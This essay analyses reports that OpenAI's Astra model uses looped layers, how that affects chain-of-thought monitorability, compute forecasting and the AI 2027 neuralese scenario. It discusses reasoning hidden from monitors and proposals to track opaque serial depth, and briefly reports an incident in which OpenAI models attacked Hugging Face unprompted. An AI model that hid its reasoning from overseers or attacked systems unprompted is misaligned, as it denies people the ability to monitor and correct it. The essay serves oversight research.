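On September 1, two days before Astra's release, The Information reported in *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* that OpenAI had used recurrent depth, another name for looping, in the model. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, attributes the report to one anonymous person with knowledge of Astra's development. Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, writes that OpenAI used the technique for only part of the model. Several OpenAI researchers said the company had limited the looping to keep Astra's reasoning readable.

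Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, did not deny the report. He wrote on X that the depth of the computation graph in OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Depth here is the length of the longest chain of dependent calculations. If that is right, Astra can take at most twice as many sequential steps as GPT-4 before it has to write a token.

It doesn't reveal the loop count. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's layer count, but Vegesna and Dahal (2026) estimate in *Computational depth is all you need* that frontier models have around 100 layers, about the same as GPT-3 had six years earlier. If GPT-4 had 100 layers, Astra's effective depth could be up to about 200. The table shows four hypothetical designs that would all fit.

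| Design | Layers that run once | Shared layers | Passes | Layers stored | Effective depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loop | 200 | 0 | 1 | 200 | 200 |
| Whole stack, run twice | 0 | 100 | 2 | 100 | 200 |
| Small block, many passes | 40 | 10 | 16 | 50 | 200 |
| Short loop in a deep model | 80 | 20 | 2 | 100 | 120 |

Even Huginn would fit, since its effective depth is 132 with 32 passes. Huginn still had to write out its reasoning at that depth, as it solved only about 5 percent of GSM8K problems when it gave just the answer. Hashim infers from Pachocki's number that Astra also has to write down much of its reasoning. This is plausible, but a limit on the number of steps doesn't limit how much a model can do in each step. Astra could have much wider layers than GPT-4, and its training was certainly different.

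The limit also depends on how Pachocki counted depth. If a token's first pass can read the results of earlier tokens' last pass, as happens when Huginn shares its cache between passes, a chain of hidden calculations can run from token to token and grow with the length of the text. The full chain would soon exceed twice GPT-4's depth, so Pachocki's statement rules out this design only if he counted those paths.

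It is also unclear how much of Astra's improvement comes from looping. OpenAI's release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. To isolate the loop's effect, OpenAI would need to compare Astra with an unlooped model trained on the same data with the same compute. Pachocki promised to share more about the architecture, but his next essay, five days after the news broke, gave no loop count and no such comparison.

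### The dispute over readable reasoning

The report alarmed many AI safety researchers, because developers read a model's chain of thought to find out what it is doing and why, and more reasoning inside the network could leave less for them to read. A year earlier, in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Pachocki and researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations had recommended more research on this monitoring, which they called promising but imperfect because some misbehavior goes unnoticed.

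Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the AI industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford, policy director at the think tank AI Policy Network, told Kahn that the technique was "potentially reckless". He pointed to an incident in July, when several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face without instructions to do so. Reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways investigators could work out what had happened.

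Others worried more about the precedent than about Astra. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on governance at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, told Pachocki that other companies might take looping further even if OpenAI did not. A company that sees a competitor gain from a little looping has a reason to try more.

Pachocki agrees that monitoring is getting harder, but in *An Alien Mind* (2026) he attributes this to three causes other than the architecture. First, models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and software tools. Developers try not to train the reasoning itself, but they have to supervise many of those messages. Second, models have become better at reasoning about their own reasoning. Third, better pretraining has made them much smarter even when they write no reasoning.

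In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, the machine learning writer Raschka (2026) argues that looping is unlikely to be the cause of shorter written reasoning. Stronger models make fewer mistakes and backtrack less, so they write less. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, needs 80 percent more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol to perform about as well, yet nobody complained that Sol was harder to interpret. Raschka accepts that a model with more passes may need fewer written steps, but points out that making the model larger has the same effect.

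This argument seems right at equal depth. But looping can add depth without storing more layers, although the developer still has to train the model for the extra passes.

OpenAI's tests confirm that Astra is harder to monitor than earlier models. Its system card, OpenAI's safety report on the model, describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports the same decline relative to Sol, but also calls Astra better aligned. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. If the flags came partly from reading chains of thought, that comparison is harder to interpret, because Astra's chains of thought reveal less.

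None of this shows whether looping caused the decline. Pachocki's third cause is greater ability without written reasoning, which a successful loop would also produce. Outside observers can't tell whether that ability came from better pretraining or a better architecture. A version of Astra built without looping but otherwise identical would help settle this question too.

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) would give outsiders more information. Redwood, an AI safety organization, wants companies to report the opaque serial depth of their strongest models, including internal ones. Opaque serial depth is roughly the longest chain of computation a model can carry out without writing anything readable. Third parties would verify the numbers, for example by interviewing employees, so companies would not have to reveal their designs.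 Redwood suggests giving the depth as a multiple of an open model's, which would be more informative than a comparison with GPT-4 because anyone could check the open model's depth.

Redwood also suggests comparing models' performance without a chain of thought to their overall performance. Both scores normally rise together as models improve. If a new architecture raised the score without a chain of thought much more than the usual trend, the model would probably be doing more of its reasoning internally. Forecasters could use this measure even if a company kept its model's loop count secret.

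### Counting compute instead of parameters

A forecaster who knows only how many parameters a looped model stores can badly underestimate its compute. By the usual estimate of six FLOPs per parameter and token, training Huginn's 3.5 billion parameters on 800 billion tokens would take

6 × 3.5 billion × 800 billion ≈ 1.7 × 10²² FLOPs.

But Geiping and colleagues estimated that training it took about as much compute per token as training a 32-billion-parameter model. That gives 1.5 × 10²³ FLOPs, nine times as many. A better estimate counts the shared parameters once per pass and corrects for any gradients that training skips.

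The error is smaller for models with few passes. Raschka describes Nanbeige4.2-3B, a model released for download in July 2026 that runs its 22 layers twice. Nanbeige's developers found that a third pass improved the model, but not by enough to justify the compute. If other developers reach the same conclusion, forecasters who rely on parameter counts will be off by a factor of about two rather than nine.

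Compute per token predicts capability better than parameter count does, but it overstates how well a looped model will do on factual questions.

A forecast of what a model costs to use also depends on how many tokens it writes. Kahn reports that looping reduces the compute needed per prompt. This is true only if the looped model replaces a larger one or writes much less. Suppose a loop doubles the compute per token and the model then writes 40 percent fewer tokens. Generating an answer takes 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 times as much compute as before. To break even, the model would have to write half as many tokens, and there is little evidence so far that looping shortens written reasoning that much.

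### How many months is a gain worth?

If looping lets a developer reach the same performance with less training compute, forecasters can treat it as an efficiency multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a model without looping would need 1.5 times as much training compute to perform equally well. The developer then reaches each level of performance as early as if it had 1.5 times its actual compute.

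How much time that saves depends on how fast compute is growing. If compute grows by a factor of G each year, a multiplier of M is worth

months gained = 12 × log M / log G.

Vegesna and Dahal write that leading AI companies have scaled up test-time reasoning 10,000-fold in six years. That is a factor of 10,000^(1/6), or about 4.6, per year. At this rate, a 1.5-fold multiplier is worth

12 × log 1.5 / log 4.6 ≈ 3.2 months.

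This growth rate is for computation in use, and training compute may grow faster or more slowly. The table therefore also includes a lower and a higher rate, chosen only for comparison.

| Efficiency multiplier | Compute grows 3-fold a year | 4.6-fold | 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.0 months | 1.4 months | 1.0 months |
| 1.5 | 4.4 months | 3.2 months | 2.1 months |
| 3.1 | 12.4 months | 8.8 months | 5.9 months |

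The faster compute grows, the less time a multiplier saves, because the developer would soon have had the extra compute anyway. A 1.5-fold multiplier moves a forecast of January 2029 to about late September 2028, and it moves a forecast of January 2031 earlier by the same three months. The gain comes only once, so progress doesn't speed up after that unless developers keep finding better loops.

A multiplier of 1.5 is also high compared with published experiments. *SMELT*'s savings of 15 to 18 percent amount to a multiplier of about 1.2, or six weeks of growth at 4.6-fold per year. For the four-pass models of Schwethelm and colleagues, which stored fewer parameters, the multiplier is about 0.6, which is a loss.

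Both results concern average text prediction, so a forecast of mathematical or programming ability might need a higher number. The looped mixture-of-experts model of Chen and colleagues kept up with a larger single-pass model only on reasoning, so looping could make a forecast about reasoning earlier and one about general knowledge later. The model also uses more compute per token, which affects forecasts of how many copies a company can afford to run.

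Forecasters should also avoid counting the gain twice. Many forecasts already assume that better algorithms will keep making training more efficient at about the past rate. New architectures are part of that trend, so a typical gain from looping is already in the forecast. Only a gain well above the usual rate would justify an earlier date.

A drop in monitorability could push the date later. Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit general AI progress. If a loop lets a developer build a model three months sooner, but the developer then spends three extra months checking that it is safe, the release date doesn't change.

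### A projection for deeper networks

Vegesna and Dahal, of the research group Q Labs, report that standard language models need 1.6 times as much compute as deeper ones at 10²⁰ FLOPs, and project that this ratio will rise to 3.1 at 10²⁶ FLOPs.

Their result is about depth and does not depend on sharing weights. It comes from two techniques. The first starts with a shallower model and adds layers partway through training, on the theory that networks learn simple patterns first and need the extra layers only later. The second, a boundary operator, normalizes the internal state at intervals and adds the output of an earlier block back in. Without it, the later layers of a very deep network contribute almost nothing. The operator resembles input injection in looped models, but the layers here have their own parameters.

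The researchers also distinguish a model's number of layers from its computational depth, which is the number of layers that influence the prediction. To estimate computational depth, they convert the internal state after each block into a prediction and find the block where that prediction comes close to the final one. If this happens after 60 of 100 blocks, the last 40 change the prediction little. A model may therefore do less sequential work than its parameter count or layer count suggests.

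The projection rests on a small difference between two fitted curves. Both have the form

L = E + (C / C₀)^(−γ),

where L is the loss, C is training compute, E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute and C₀ is a constant. The exponent γ sets how fast the loss falls. Vegesna and Dahal fitted 0.1112 for standard models and 0.1168 for the deeper ones. Setting the two losses equal gives a multiplier proportional to

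C^(1 − 0.1112/0.1168) ≈ C^0.048.

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore raises the multiplier by about 12 percent. Six such increases nearly double it, from 1.6 to 3.1.

A small error in either exponent would change the projection a lot. If the true value for the deeper models were 0.1140, halfway between the two fits, the multiplier at 10²⁶ FLOPs would be about 2.2. If the exponents were equal, it would stay at 1.6. The projection also assumes that both curves keep their shape while compute grows a millionfold. The 3.1 is best treated as an optimistic scenario, and the 1.6 as evidence from small models.

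Evidence is mixed on whether looping itself helps more at larger scale. The savings in *SMELT* grew with the training budget, but Schwethelm and colleagues found a gap between looped and fixed-depth models that did not close with scale. If greater depth does become more valuable, looping would be one way to get it without storing more parameters, but Q Labs' result doesn't show that repeated layers would work as well as separate ones.

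Depth may also bring abilities that a forecast based on a smooth multiplier would miss. Vegesna and Dahal repeated an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which a simulated humanoid learned to get through a maze. In the original experiment, an agent with 4 layers fell over or threw itself towards the goal. With 16 layers it walked upright, with 64 it reached the maze wall and collapsed against it, and with 256 it folded itself over the wall. A forecaster who extrapolated the average score of the shallow agents would not have expected an agent to climb the wall. However, this was a small network learning one physical task, and language models may not improve in such distinct steps.

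### What AI 2027 predicted

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop over the following years. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses thousands of automated researchers to find several algorithmic breakthroughs in March 2027. One of them adds latent reasoning to the written chain of thought, in the form of "neuralese", a stream of internal states that people can't read.

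Reports of Astra's loop came about six months before that date, but its design differs from the one in *AI 2027*. In that scenario, the model sends its internal state from its last layers back to its first ones as it moves through the text, so hidden reasoning can continue for as long as the model runs. A standard looped model starts its loop afresh with each token. Astra's depth is also limited, if Pachocki's figure counts every hidden path. Astra still writes a chain of thought, which OpenAI monitors less effectively than before.

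The scenario also gives a reason why companies had not adopted neuralese by 2025, which helps explain why a milder form, looping over depth, came first. If each token needs the final state of the one before, training can't process all the tokens of a text at once, and much of the hardware sits idle. Looping over depth gives a model some extra hidden computation, but each pass can still process all the tokens in parallel, which is the main advantage of transformers.

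The published experiment closest to the scenario's design is the thought-token model of Huang, He and colleagues. It predicted text almost as well as an ordinary model with about twice as many parameters. This saves a useful amount of memory but is far from the breakthrough the scenario describes.

As of early December 2026, the prediction has three months left. Astra's timing supports it, since a leading company adopted some form of recurrence earlier than the scenario expected, but Astra does not yet count as neuralese. Stronger evidence would be a frontier model whose hidden depth grows with the length of its output, or one that solves long problems about as well without written reasoning as with it.
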